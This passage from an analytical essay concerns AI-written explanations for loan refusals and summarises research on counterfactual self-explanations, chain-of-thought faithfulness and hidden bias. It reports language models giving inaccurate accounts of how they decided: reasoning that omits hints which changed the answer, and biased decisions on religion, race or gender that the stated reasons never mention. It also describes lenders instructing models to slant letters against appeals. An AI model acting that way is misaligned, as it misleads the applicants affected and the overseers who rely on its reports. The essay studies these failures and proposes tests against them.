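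Asking a model to reconsider without new information doesn't help either. Research that Pavlíček and colleagues cite found that models revising their own answers in this way turn right answers into wrong ones at least as often as they correct wrong ones. An appeal is more likely to correct a mistake if it adds something new, such as the applicant's receipt for the loan she repaid, or a reviewer who took no part in the refusal. The reviewer should read the lender's reasons as well as the applicant's case, since one-sided arguments changed so many verdicts.

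A lender that wants better first decisions should have its AI collect the facts in the applicant's favour before anyone decides. If the lender uses a fixed formula, it should send those facts to an officer who can override the cut-off.

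## Whether the AI's account matches how it decided

The lender can take its explanation directly from the loan formula's calculation, and anyone can confirm that €7,500 more income would have brought the applicant from 7 to 10. A language model leaves no such calculation to check. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a model that reads her whole file and writes "Refuse". When an employee asks why, the model writes that her debts are too high for her income. Her debts may have led to the refusal, or the model may only be repeating a reason lenders often give for refusals.

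An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the decision. Researchers call it plausible if it convinces people or resembles what a person would have said. An explanation can be one without being the other, and a reader can judge only whether it is plausible.

### Explanations written as new text

A language model writes its explanation in the same way as it wrote its decision, by producing one piece of text after another. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that it has no information about the first process to draw on when it carries out the second. It does have the applicant's file, the word "Refuse" and a vast store of text about why banks turn people down, which is enough for a confident and well-organised paragraph. Nobody has to be lying for that paragraph to be wrong. (A decider may also shape its explanation on purpose, but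 that is a separate problem.)

Asking for the reasons before the decision helps somewhat, but the decision still depends on everything else in the file, and the model can leave something that mattered out of its reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that asking a model to explain itself can change its answers, so if a lender tests its model without explanations and then turns them on, the model may decide slightly differently than it did in testing.

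### How to test an explanation

Suppose the model writes that it would have approved the applicant if she had earned €47,500. The lender can change her income to that figure, leave the rest of the file alone, and give it to the model again in a fresh session. If the model approves her, the claim was true. The session has to be fresh because a model that can see its earlier claim may approve her just to match it.

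The same method works for a statement of reasons. If the stated reason is her debts, the lender can lower the debt figure and see whether the decision changes. If the model still refuses her with the figure set to zero, her debts weren't the deciding factor.

Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that such tests are less reliable for language models than for older systems. A model can give different answers to the same file, and something as small as a missing comma can change the result. An altered file may also look odd. If the lender raises the income listed in her file but leaves her old payslips in, the model might refuse her because the documents don't match.

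Repeating the test accounts for randomness in the model's decisions. If the model refuses the original file in 19 of 20 runs and approves the altered one in 18 of 20, the explanation is good. If it refuses the original in only 11 of 20, the most important thing to tell the applicant is that the model refuses her file only slightly more often than it approves it.

### Seven models and three prediction tasks

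Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested counterfactual explanations from seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The models had three tasks:

- predicting from age and education whether an American earned more than $50,000
- predicting from floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors whether a house cost more than $1.5 million
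- predicting from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol whether a patient had heart disease.

The researchers created every possible combination of these inputs, which came to 1,920 people, 1,600 houses and 1,936 patients, and recorded each model's answer to every one, so they knew exactly where its answers switched from one to the other. They compared each model's explanations only with its own answers, so it didn't matter whether those answers were right about the real world.

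They then asked each model to revise each case so that the model would have given the opposite answer. A revision is valid if the model gives the opposite answer to it in a new session. It is minimal if no smaller revision would have changed the answer.

The researchers measure the size of a revision by dividing the change in each input by that input's full range and averaging the results, so the largest possible revision is 1. In the income task, ages run from 17 to 96, a range of 79 years, and education has 24 levels, a range of 23 steps. Changing only a person's age from 30 to 40 is a revision of (10/79 + 0)/2, or about 0.06. If one more step of education would have been enough, the smallest revision was (0 + 1/23)/2, or about 0.02, and the model overshot by 0.04.

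The researchers made the request in two ways. In one version, they asked for any revision that would flip the answer, and in the other they asked for the smallest. These are the averages across the seven models, with the overshoot calculated only for valid revisions:

| Task | Valid, any revision | Overshoot | Valid, smallest revision | Overshoot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
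| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the models could make any revision, they nearly always flipped their answer, but they often changed far more than they needed to. To get a house above $1.5 million, o3 chose the biggest house in the data 46% of the time, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. When the researchers asked for the smallest revision, the models usually changed too little to flip the answer. Across all tasks, the models found the exact smallest revision in 2.9% of cases when any revision was allowed and in 14.9% when asked for the smallest.

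Mayne and colleagues ruled out some innocent explanations for the failures. To check whether the models' answers were too erratic to have a clear switching point, they reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B. Of the revisions that had failed, 91.4% failed under every wording. In a separate test of whether models could measure distance, o3 picked the closest of four cases every time.

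The models don't seem to try to predict their own behaviour. In 30 samples of its reasoning about house prices, one version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote about the boundary as if it belonged to another system, and never considered what its own answer would be. When the researchers told it to predict its own answers to at least five candidate revisions, the share of valid revisions rose only from 21% to 23%. They point out that ordinary training rewards a model for predicting the world, but never for predicting what it would do in another session.

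### What the applicant would get wrong

Suppose the lender's language model would approve the applicant if she earned €47,500. If the lender asks it for any change that would have led to approval, it might write, "We would have approved you if you had earned €80,000." That is true, but she would reasonably conclude that she has no chance, and she might give up on a loan she could get after one promotion. She also wouldn't know that she had only narrowly missed, which is a good argument for contesting the refusal.

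If the lender asks for the smallest change, the model might wrongly write €42,000. She could get a €2,000 raise, apply again and be refused again, still without understanding what the lender wants. She might then contest the second refusal as a mistake, although the model had applied the same standard both times.

The lender can avoid both failures by running the model on altered files, as in Wachter and colleagues' method, instead of asking it to guess. If the model refuses her at an income of €40,000 and approves her at €80,000, the lender tries the midpoint, €60,000. If the model approves that, the lender tries €50,000, and so on, halving the gap each time. Six runs narrow the gap from €40,000 to €625, provided that the model never penalises a higher income. Even repeating each run 20 times takes only 120 runs, and the lender can truthfully report the result.

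### Larger and newer models

Larger models do much better on some tasks. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten Llama and Qwen models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and to judge whether one sentence followed from another. They then asked each model to edit the text as little as possible to flip its own answer. With the plain version of the request, the smallest Llama model succeeded on 3% of film reviews and the largest Qwen model on 94%. Success rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

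The models with 7 billion parameters or more succeeded over 60% of the time on both tasks. That is well above the averages of 20–36% for the smallest revisions in the earlier study, but these tasks are easier. Replacing "dull" with "enjoyable" flips a film review from negative to positive without requiring knowledge of the model's exact threshold, whereas a loan applicant needs to know whether the figure is €42,000 or €47,500. The researchers measured how close each edit stayed to the original text but didn't check whether a smaller edit would have worked.

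Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models name the key words behind their answer before editing the text. The edits were then usually smaller and matched the words human readers had marked as important. They conclude that this step also made the explanations less faithful, but their figures are more mixed. On average, these edits flipped the answer 63% of the time, compared with 62% for the plain request and 65% when the model could see its original answer. Still, the explanations came to look more like human reasoning without becoming clearly more accurate about the model, and a lender that judged them by how sensible they sounded would not have noticed the lack of clear improvement.

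More encouraging evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. One model might predict that a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then has to guess the first one's answer about a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculate the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

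(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model guesses right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 30%, because accuracy rose by 6 of a possible 20 percentage points. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. The advantage was small, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, but it held in all five model families. This is evidence against the claim that a model has no information at all about what produced its answer.

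The result is compatible with the failures on the smallest-change tasks. A model's explanation might be right that income matters a lot to its decisions but badly wrong about where the cut-off is. The applicant would learn something useful from "income mattered most", but she shouldn't trust an exact figure unless the lender has tested it.

Some explanations are also much worse than the averages suggest. Depending on the model, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations led all five guessing models to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Overall, 7.7% of GPT-5.2's explanations misled all five models. At that rate, a lender sending 10,000 refusals would send 770 seriously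 misleading explanations, though nobody knows whether the rate would be similar for loans.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that training models on specially constructed explanations may make their explanations more faithful, including in styles the training didn't cover.

### What the stated reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that a particular answer was right, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to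 be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lender can't take length as a sign of candour.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on how developers had trained the model than on its size. These figures are rough, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

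The more worrying finding for refusal letters is that the models mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time in their preliminary reasoning but only about 28.6% of the time in their answers, according to a keyword count. A loan file can easily contain a hint, such as a branch employee's note that reads "Probably a refusal". If the model follows the note, this may appear in its reasoning but not in the text it writes for the applicant. The lender should therefore keep the reasoning and let a reviewer read it.

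Reading an AI's reasoning won't always be enough to tell how it decided. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés and asked whether to interview each candidate, varying only the name and pronouns. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate, and in a simple version of the task they showed little bias. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of Meta's company culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

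None of the reasoning that the researchers examined mentioned race or gender. This included the reasoning for all 63 résumés in one test on which Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision when the name changed. For example, it recommended an interview for "Tamika Williams" because her skills from government IT work would transfer to a technology company. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

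*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to loans and university admissions, and automated the search for hidden influences. One model reads a few applications and proposes features that might affect the decision. For each feature, the system writes two versions of each application that differ in that feature and gives both to the model being tested. It reports the feature if the decisions shift significantly in one direction and the tested model cites the feature as a reason in no more than 30% of the decisions that changed.

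On 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from majority ones. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed with the applicant's religion. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, the model called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in one version and found that creditworthiness outweighed the same debts in the other. Gemma 3 27B approved people with good English 4.8 points more often and people who wrote formally 4.4 points more often, mostly without citing either feature.

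Changing one feature of an application can accidentally change others, and a quality check discarded 42% of the proposed features for reasons like this. An unmentioned influence isn't always unfair, either. But the religion example shows how little an applicant can learn from one letter. "Your debts are too high for your income" would look reasonable to her, and she would need to see the other version to know something was wrong.

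Unbiased-looking reasoning isn't good evidence of an unbiased decision. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found only a limited correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers across five models, below 0.6 in most cases. To find such bias, the lender or a regulator has to compare decisions on paired files. Karvonen and Marks cut the bias to below 2.5% by neutralising the patterns inside the model that corresponded to race and gender. That made the decisions fairer, though it wouldn't make the model any better at explaining them.

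### Claims about the decider and claims about the case

All these failures concern claims about the decider. "You would have been approved with €7,500 more" describes how the lender's model would have behaved, so it is false if the model would still have refused her. "Your rent record shows reliability" is a claim about the case, and whether her bank statements show 72 punctual payments doesn't depend on the model's inner process.

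A refusal letter can mix the two kinds of claim:

| Sentence in the letter | What it is about | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We refused you because of your debts." | The decider | Lower the debts in her file and run the model again |
| "We would have approved you if you had earned €47,500." | The decider | Run the model with that income |
| "You made 72 rent payments, all on time." | The case | Read her bank statements |
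| "People who pay rent on time are more likely to repay a loan." | The case | Compare the lender's past borrowers |

The applicant can check the claim about her payments herself. Somebody needs access to the same version of the model to check either claim about the decider. A language model can also invent facts about a case, but anyone with the file can catch these errors.

Todd Baker's rejection contained both kinds of claim. The model accurately listed his strengths, including more than 20 years in IT, a degree in electrical engineering and experience supervising staff. Its explanation for rejecting him was incomplete at best, because it had accepted the same résumé under the name Tamika Williams. Its argument for interviewing her would make a good best-case statement for him, since everything in it about her experience is equally true of his. He could use that argument in an appeal even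 if he never found out that his name had mattered.

Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly recommend treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as accounts of its reasoning. They also insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That is right about advice to earn €7,500 more, which is useless if the model would still reject the applicant. But it is too strict for the rent argument, which she can safely put to a reviewer even if the model never used it, because the reviewer will judge it by her bank statements and what the lender knows about tenants.

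A best-case statement can't replace an explanation of the decision. It could be accurate and still leave out that an applicant's religion counted against her. The CJEU's ruling in CK's case also gives people a right to information about the decider.

### The implied claim that somebody weighed the argument

A best-case statement also implies something about how the decision was made. If the lender prints the rent argument in a refusal letter with its reply underneath, the applicant will assume that the lender weighed the argument before refusing her. That may be false. The model may have written the argument after the refusal, or it may have received the bank statements and given them no weight. The original formula has no term for rent, so if the lender used it, only an employee could have weighed the argument.

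Records can show whether the argument existed before the decision, but not whether it had any influence. To find that out, the lender has to test the model, and it won't learn much from one file. If the model refuses the applicant both with and without her rent history, the history may have had no effect, or it may have helped her but not enough. The lender could instead take 200 applicants who were close to the line and had good rent histories, and run each file with and without them. If the model approves 60 with the histories and 40 without, it is giving rent some weight. If it approves 41 with them and 40 without, the lender has no grounds for telling people that it considered their rent.

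How much this matters depends on what the argument is for. An applicant can use it in an appeal whether or not it played a part in the decision. But if the lender includes the argument to show her that it understood her case before refusing her, that has to be true. A lender that can't support this claim should say something like: "Our system wrote this argument after it had refused your application. The argument played no part in the decision, but you can use it if you appeal."

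## Whether the decider will write the account to suit itself

A lender can mislead an applicant without telling her anything false, because several true explanations usually fit the same refusal and the lender chooses which one she reads. The lender also has to pay for reviewing any appeal, so it saves money if she doesn't appeal.

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe other motives, such as avoiding legal claims, putting off unwanted customers and making money from the explanation. A bank could suggest an easy change to people it likes, such as asking for a slightly smaller loan, and tell everyone else to double their income. It could also recommend whichever change would get someone a loan at the interest rate that earns the bank the most.

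A lender has some reason to help an applicant it has rejected, since it earns nothing from a good borrower it turns away. But an insurer that refuses to pay for an operation keeps the money if the patient gives up. How much to distrust a decider's account therefore depends on what the decider gains when a refusal stands.

### Many true explanations for one decision

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) starts from this conflict of interest. Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation they can get, but a bank wants one that is hard to contest when it expects a refused customer to use the explanation against it. The paper criticises post-hoc explanations, which are produced in a separate step after the decision.

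We expect a witness in court to tell the truth about what she saw. According to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated model usually has no single true reason for its decision that an explanation could report. There are only different ways to summarise what it does, and the company has four things to choose:

- **The method.** Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one prediction about one person in American census data. SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, gave a large share to the person's age. Another method, DiCE, gave the largest share to capital gains.
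- **The method's settings.** LIME's weights depend on how many altered copies of the person's data it makes and how far from the original it looks. Counterfactuals depend on how the company measures distance.
- **The decision boundary**, which is where the model switches from refusal to approval. Two models of German credit risk were 76% and 74% accurate. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other.
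- **The reference data**, meaning the people with whom some methods compare the applicant. In an invented example with two groups, comparing someone with everybody instead of just their own group shifted almost all the importance from one input to another.

A reader can't easily detect a bad explanation. Bordt and colleagues trained one model on real breast cancer diagnoses and another on randomly assigned ones. The first model was right 96% of the time and the second 36%, but the explanations that the SHAP method produced for them were hard to tell apart.

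These are demonstrations on small data sets, and Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that different methods often partly agree. But a company needs only one convenient explanation per person, and it has many to choose from. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each individual in the German credit data. Goethals and colleagues compared ten counterfactual methods on one refused applicant in Australian data. One method found no counterfactual, another changed only the entry for a bank account, and a third changed all 14 inputs.

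### Choosing the nearest change

Even the simple loan formula leaves the lender some choice. The applicant's nearest counterfactual was €7,500 more income because the lender divided each change by its typical spread, which was €15,000 for income and 8 percentage points for debt. Suppose it uses spreads of €10,000 and 15 points instead:

| Change | Distance with the original spreads | Distance with the new spreads |
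| --- | --- | --- |
| Earn €7,500 more | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Cut debt to 24% of income | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Stay 18 more months in the job | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The letter now advises her to cut her debt to 24%. Both pieces of advice are true, and the lender could defend either set of spreads, perhaps by calculating one from this year's applicants and the other from the last ten years'. A lender that hopes she will go away might suggest the raise, which she may not be able to get, while one that sells debt-consolidation loans might suggest cutting the debt.

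The same freedom can hide discrimination. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call a counterfactual cherry-picked if another one ranks higher under the company's own rule. In their example, a 30-year-old woman earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The lender's rule is to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, so it should tell her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €28,000 and been a man. To avoid admitting this, the lender looks through the other counterfactuals and then announces that it ranks them by overall distance. The top-ranked counterfactual is now that she would have got the loan if she had earned €26,000, had a permanent job and been 31.

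Advice that looks considerate can hide discrimination. Methods that give people advice often leave out inputs they can't change, such as sex. If the Finnish lender had done this, the man it refused might have learned only that he should earn more. A lender should therefore search twice, once over the inputs the applicant can change, to give her advice, and once over all the inputs, to show her whether she has grounds to complain.

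### Models built to pass inspection

A company could also build the model itself to mislead. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks on German credit data so that a standard search found that rejected men and women needed changes of similar size to be approved. An auditor would conclude that both could reverse a rejection equally easily. But after a tiny alteration to the men's data, which the company could make privately, the same search found changes about half as large for them. The networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones. On data about crime in American communities, the hidden advantage was as much as twentyfold.

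Slack and colleagues' manipulation works on searches that move step by step from a person's own data and can get stuck on a poor answer. A method that always finds the nearest change is much harder to manipulate, and finding that change is easy for the loan formula. They found that the manipulation also became less effective when the search started from a slightly random point, used fewer inputs or ran on a smaller model, but the random start and the smaller model both reduced accuracy.

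Hinns and colleagues show that a company could use a simpler method. They set a counterfactual method never to change sex, marital status or family relationship, then claimed to be choosing the counterfactuals with the fewest changes. An auditor with the full code would have found nothing wrong after checking ten people, but would have found eight counterfactuals that broke the stated rule after checking 100.

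An auditor who relies on average quality scores would do worse. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs that differed in whether the method could change those sensitive inputs. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average. The method stops at the first answer it finds, so luck can affect the number of changes more than the restriction does.

### A "procedural sedative"

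European law largely lets companies choose how to explain their decisions. In *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025) argues that after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, companies will generate and select their own explanations, although they have an interest in avoiding blame. Regulators and courts can check what a company withholds as a trade secret, but they are already overloaded, so a company can use the procedure to delay.

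Metikoš also worries about explanations that people like. Research on procedural fairness finds that people can value taking part in a decision even when their participation doesn't affect the result. A kind and sensible explanation could therefore calm someone who has good grounds to object, without helping her object.

Metikoš goes too far in claiming that the GDPR gives people no right to an accurate explanation. The Court requires companies to explain the procedure they "actually applied", so an invented explanation would break the law. But "You would have got the loan if you had earned €7,500 more" is accurate, and an applicant who sees nothing else can't tell what the lender left out.

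Metikoš would prefer companies to use models simple enough to explain reliably, and hopes that courts will read Article 86 of the AI Act as requiring this for important decisions. That would help a lot, because if the lender gives the applicant its whole formula and her data, she can work out every counterfactual herself.

### How a lender could slant a best-case statement

A best-case statement gives the lender even more freedom, because nobody has a formula for the strongest argument. Instead of the rent argument, the lender could write:

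> There is a lot to like in your application. You have been in your job for three years, and we understand that you need a car to get to work. Unfortunately, these points did not outweigh your debts. Many people find it helpful to work on their finances before they apply again.

This could all be true. But the lender has chosen an argument it can easily rebut, the car. Her time in the job is a better point, but the formula has already counted it. The letter leaves out her 72 rent payments and the fact that she was only three points short. Its last sentence encourages her to wait and doesn't mention that she can appeal.

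The lender can also print the rent argument and dismiss it unfairly. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) lists faults in the reasoning that language models give for biased choices, including ignoring the other side's benefits, calling a drawback "minor" without saying why, and exaggerating fears to force a conclusion. A reviewer could look for the same faults in a lender's reply. For example, "Your rent record is positive but not significant" dismisses the argument without giving a reason. A reply such as "Tenants with your record defaulted as often as other borrowers last year" gives a reason that someone can check.

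AI can write very persuasively. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change others' views on British policy issues. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity, so it can affect what people do as well as what they think.

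The AI's advantage came from how much information it could supply. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A four-sentence letter therefore gives a lender less power to persuade than these results suggest. The risk is greater in a chat window, where an applicant can ask whether she should appeal and the AI can reply with 300 words of true reasons not to.

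### Does a model defend its own verdict?

The company can slant the letter to suit itself through its instructions to the model. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that companies routinely add their own instructions, called a system prompt, to what a user types. It gives the example of a shopping assistant that a platform has told to favour certain sellers, even if they charge more. A lender could likewise tell its model to be sympathetic and not to bring up appeals.

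A model with neutral instructions might still slant the letter if it tends to defend its decisions. People often do this, and psychologists call it choice-supportive bias. In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025), Zhuang and colleagues report two forms of it in language models. The models misremembered facts in favour of the option they had chosen, and they described its neutral features favourably. A model that had refused the applicant might similarly describe her three years in the job as "only three years".

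In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave most of them advice and let them answer again. The main model they tested changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. But models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their first answer.

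Writing out its reasons doesn't seem to make a model much more stubborn. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), nine models faced a fairly confident challenge to a verdict. On average, they kept the verdict only about 3 percentage points more often when they could see their own reasons as well as the verdict. Some models became firmer, and one became less firm.

Models can write a case against their own answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models argue for wrong answers to exam questions. They then showed each argument to the model that had written it, in a new session, after it had answered the question correctly. The models dropped their correct answers between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time. These rates partly reflect how easily the models are swayed. In a comparison across models, how often a model changed its answer depended far more on which model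 read the argument than on which wrote it.

The quality of these arguments is harder to assess. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They persuaded a judge model more often when they argued for what they already believed. But when another model compared the arguments side by side, it rated those that went against the debaters' beliefs higher, especially for clarity and relevance. The judge may have shared the debaters' beliefs, which would explain some of their success when arguing for them.

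None of these experiments had a model refuse someone and then write the best case for that person. A lender could test this cheaply by taking 200 refused applications and having the model write two statements in each applicant's favour, one after seeing its refusal and one in a fresh session that never mentions it. Reviewers who didn't know which was which would pick the stronger statement in each pair. If they picked the fresh-session statements much more often than chance would predict, seeing its own refusal had led the model to write a weaker case.

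### Fixed formats and different authors

Hinns and colleagues conclude that detecting cherry-picking afterwards is too unreliable. They want companies to fix their method, distance measure and random settings in advance, preferably to an industry-wide standard. For the loan formula, the standard could be to list every change that would have been enough on its own. This needs no spreads, so the lender has nothing to choose. A complicated model has too many counterfactuals to list, so a regulator would have to set the distance measure.

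A best-case statement could have a fixed format too, with standard wording to control the tone. It might give the applicant's score and the cut-off, the facts in her favour that the score doesn't count, the best argument from those facts, and how to appeal. The lender could still write a poor argument, but a reviewer would notice if it wrote "none" under uncounted facts when she had sent six years of bank statements.

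Having a fresh copy of the model write the statement helps with the model's bias but not with the company's, because the lender still writes the instructions. A regulator could deal with that by publishing the instructions every lender must use for these statements. It should also stop lenders from using a weaker model for the statements than for refusals.

### Records and penalties

Lenders should keep the instructions, the file the model saw and every draft of the letter. If the model mentioned rent in its first draft and an employee deleted it, the record would show the deletion. But Hinns and colleagues point out that repeating a company's stated procedure proves only that the procedure could have produced the explanation. The company may still have tried other procedures and discarded the results.

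*ExpProof* (2025) offers a partial answer using cryptography. A company publicly commits to one model and one explanation method while keeping the model secret. With each explanation, it supplies a mathematical proof that it used both. The company then can't switch methods for a particular applicant, though it could still try several before committing and choose the one it liked best. Proving that a calculation followed a rule also wouldn't show that a written argument was the strongest available.

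Penalties could deter lenders from leaving out an applicant's best argument. Suppose the omission prevents one appeal for every five letters. If each appeal costs the lender €50, leaving the argument out saves €10 a letter. If a regulator checks 1% of letters, the fine for each omission found has to exceed €1,000 to make the practice unprofitable. The fine has to be higher if inspectors miss some omissions.

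The regulator would have to define an omission narrowly, because inspectors can agree that 72 punctual payments were in the file and missing from the letter, but may disagree about which of two arguments was stronger. A lender that fears fines might also list every favourable fact and bury the rent record among twenty others. A limit of three facts, with the strongest first, would prevent that.

### Testing the decisions directly

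Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner should ignore the company's explanations. To check whether an explanation relates to the model, she needs to be able to run the model on cases she chooses. Once she can do that, she can test the model for discrimination without the explanation. She should design the tests herself, because the company could choose tests to suit itself, as it can with explanations.

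Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes testing each decision by scoring the application twice, the second time with inputs such as sex, race and age set to the values of the advantaged group. The test flags a rejection if the second score would have passed, as the fictional engineer Maria's application did when she changed her graduation year.

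Barach tried this on American census data, using high income as a stand-in for passing a job screening. The 5% of decisions that the test ranked highest included 55% of the people who had been denied a favourable decision because of their protected traits. Choosing decisions by group membership found 6%. But Barach identified these people by the same rescoring that the test uses, so the result shows that the test saves reviewers time, not that it finds every unfair rejection. The test also misses any input that nobody thought to put on the list, such as a postcode that stands in for race.

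This kind of test would have exposed the Finnish lender no matter what it had written to the man it refused. But it would find nothing wrong with the loan formula, which uses only income, debt and time in the job. Somebody has to read the applicant's bank statements to discover that the letter sent to her left out her rent payments.

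## What these statements do to the people who receive them

A letter that sets out the applicant's 72 rent payments might make her feel fairly treated, prompt her to appeal, or do neither. Fairness in how a decision is made, rather than in its outcome, is usually called *procedural justice*. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* finds that contesting a decision has value both because it corrects errors and because it respects the dignity of the person who contests. A letter can serve one of these values at the expense of the other. If the applicant feels so well treated that she drops an appeal she would have won, the lender has respected her but still denied her a loan she should have had.

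Researchers know much more about how people feel than about what they do next. Yurrita (2023) objects in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that most studies treat an explanation as an end in itself and ignore the right to contest. Studies of real cases are even rarer. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the UK justice system, found no study of the effects on people when an AI helped to triage, advise on or decide their legal matters. The evaluations it found looked at the staff who operate the systems.

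### The Dublin court experiment

In November 2026 researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced the results of an experiment with 859 UK adults. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, the participants imagined that a court had decided against them with an AI's help. Some read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

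Both explanations raised trust. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and emotional trust in it rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Both also reduced people's intention to appeal, which averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with the explanation of how the AI worked, and 4.33 with the explanation of the outcome. Even 4.33 is above the middle of the scale, so participants still leaned towards appealing. But the case was imagined, and real appeals take time and sometimes money.

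The researchers found that respect accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, thinks an explanation signals that the court respects people's need to understand the decision. This partly supports the idea that a best-case statement would show an applicant that the lender had taken her seriously.

An account of how an AI works in general gives a losing party no reason to think that the court decided their case correctly. Yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as an explanation of the outcome did (0.93 points). It is a little worrying, then, that much of the effect seems to come from receiving an explanation at all, whatever it reveals about the case.

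### Why fewer appeals can be good or bad

The participants' cases were imaginary, so nobody can say whether the appeals they gave up were hopeless or sound.

Suppose that a court decides against 100 people and is wrong about 20 of them. With no explanation, 60 people appeal. With one, 45 do. The same fall could come about in very different ways:

| | Appeals in the 20 wrongly decided cases | Appeals in the 80 rightly decided cases | All appeals |
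| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Explanation puts off only people with hopeless appeals | 12 | 33 | 45 |
| Explanation puts off mostly people with sound appeals | 3 | 42 | 45 |

If the explanation works as in the second row, 15 people avoid a challenge they would have lost. If it works as in the third, nine people who would have won accept a wrong decision, and they may trust the court more afterwards. A questionnaire about trust and intentions would give the same result in both cases.

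I expect a good explanation of the outcome to deter more of the hopeless appeals because, unlike a general explanation, it shows people with weak cases why they lost. The Dublin figures fit the hopeful reading, but they fit equally well with Metikoš's fear that explanations will pacify people who have good grounds to object.

### Being heard when it can't change the result

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker staged disputes in a laboratory to compare ways of settling them. They distinguished control over the process, such as choosing what evidence the judge hears, from control over the decision itself. Participants rated procedures as fairer when the parties presented their own evidence, even if they lost. Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted control over the process mainly because it gave them some influence over the result.

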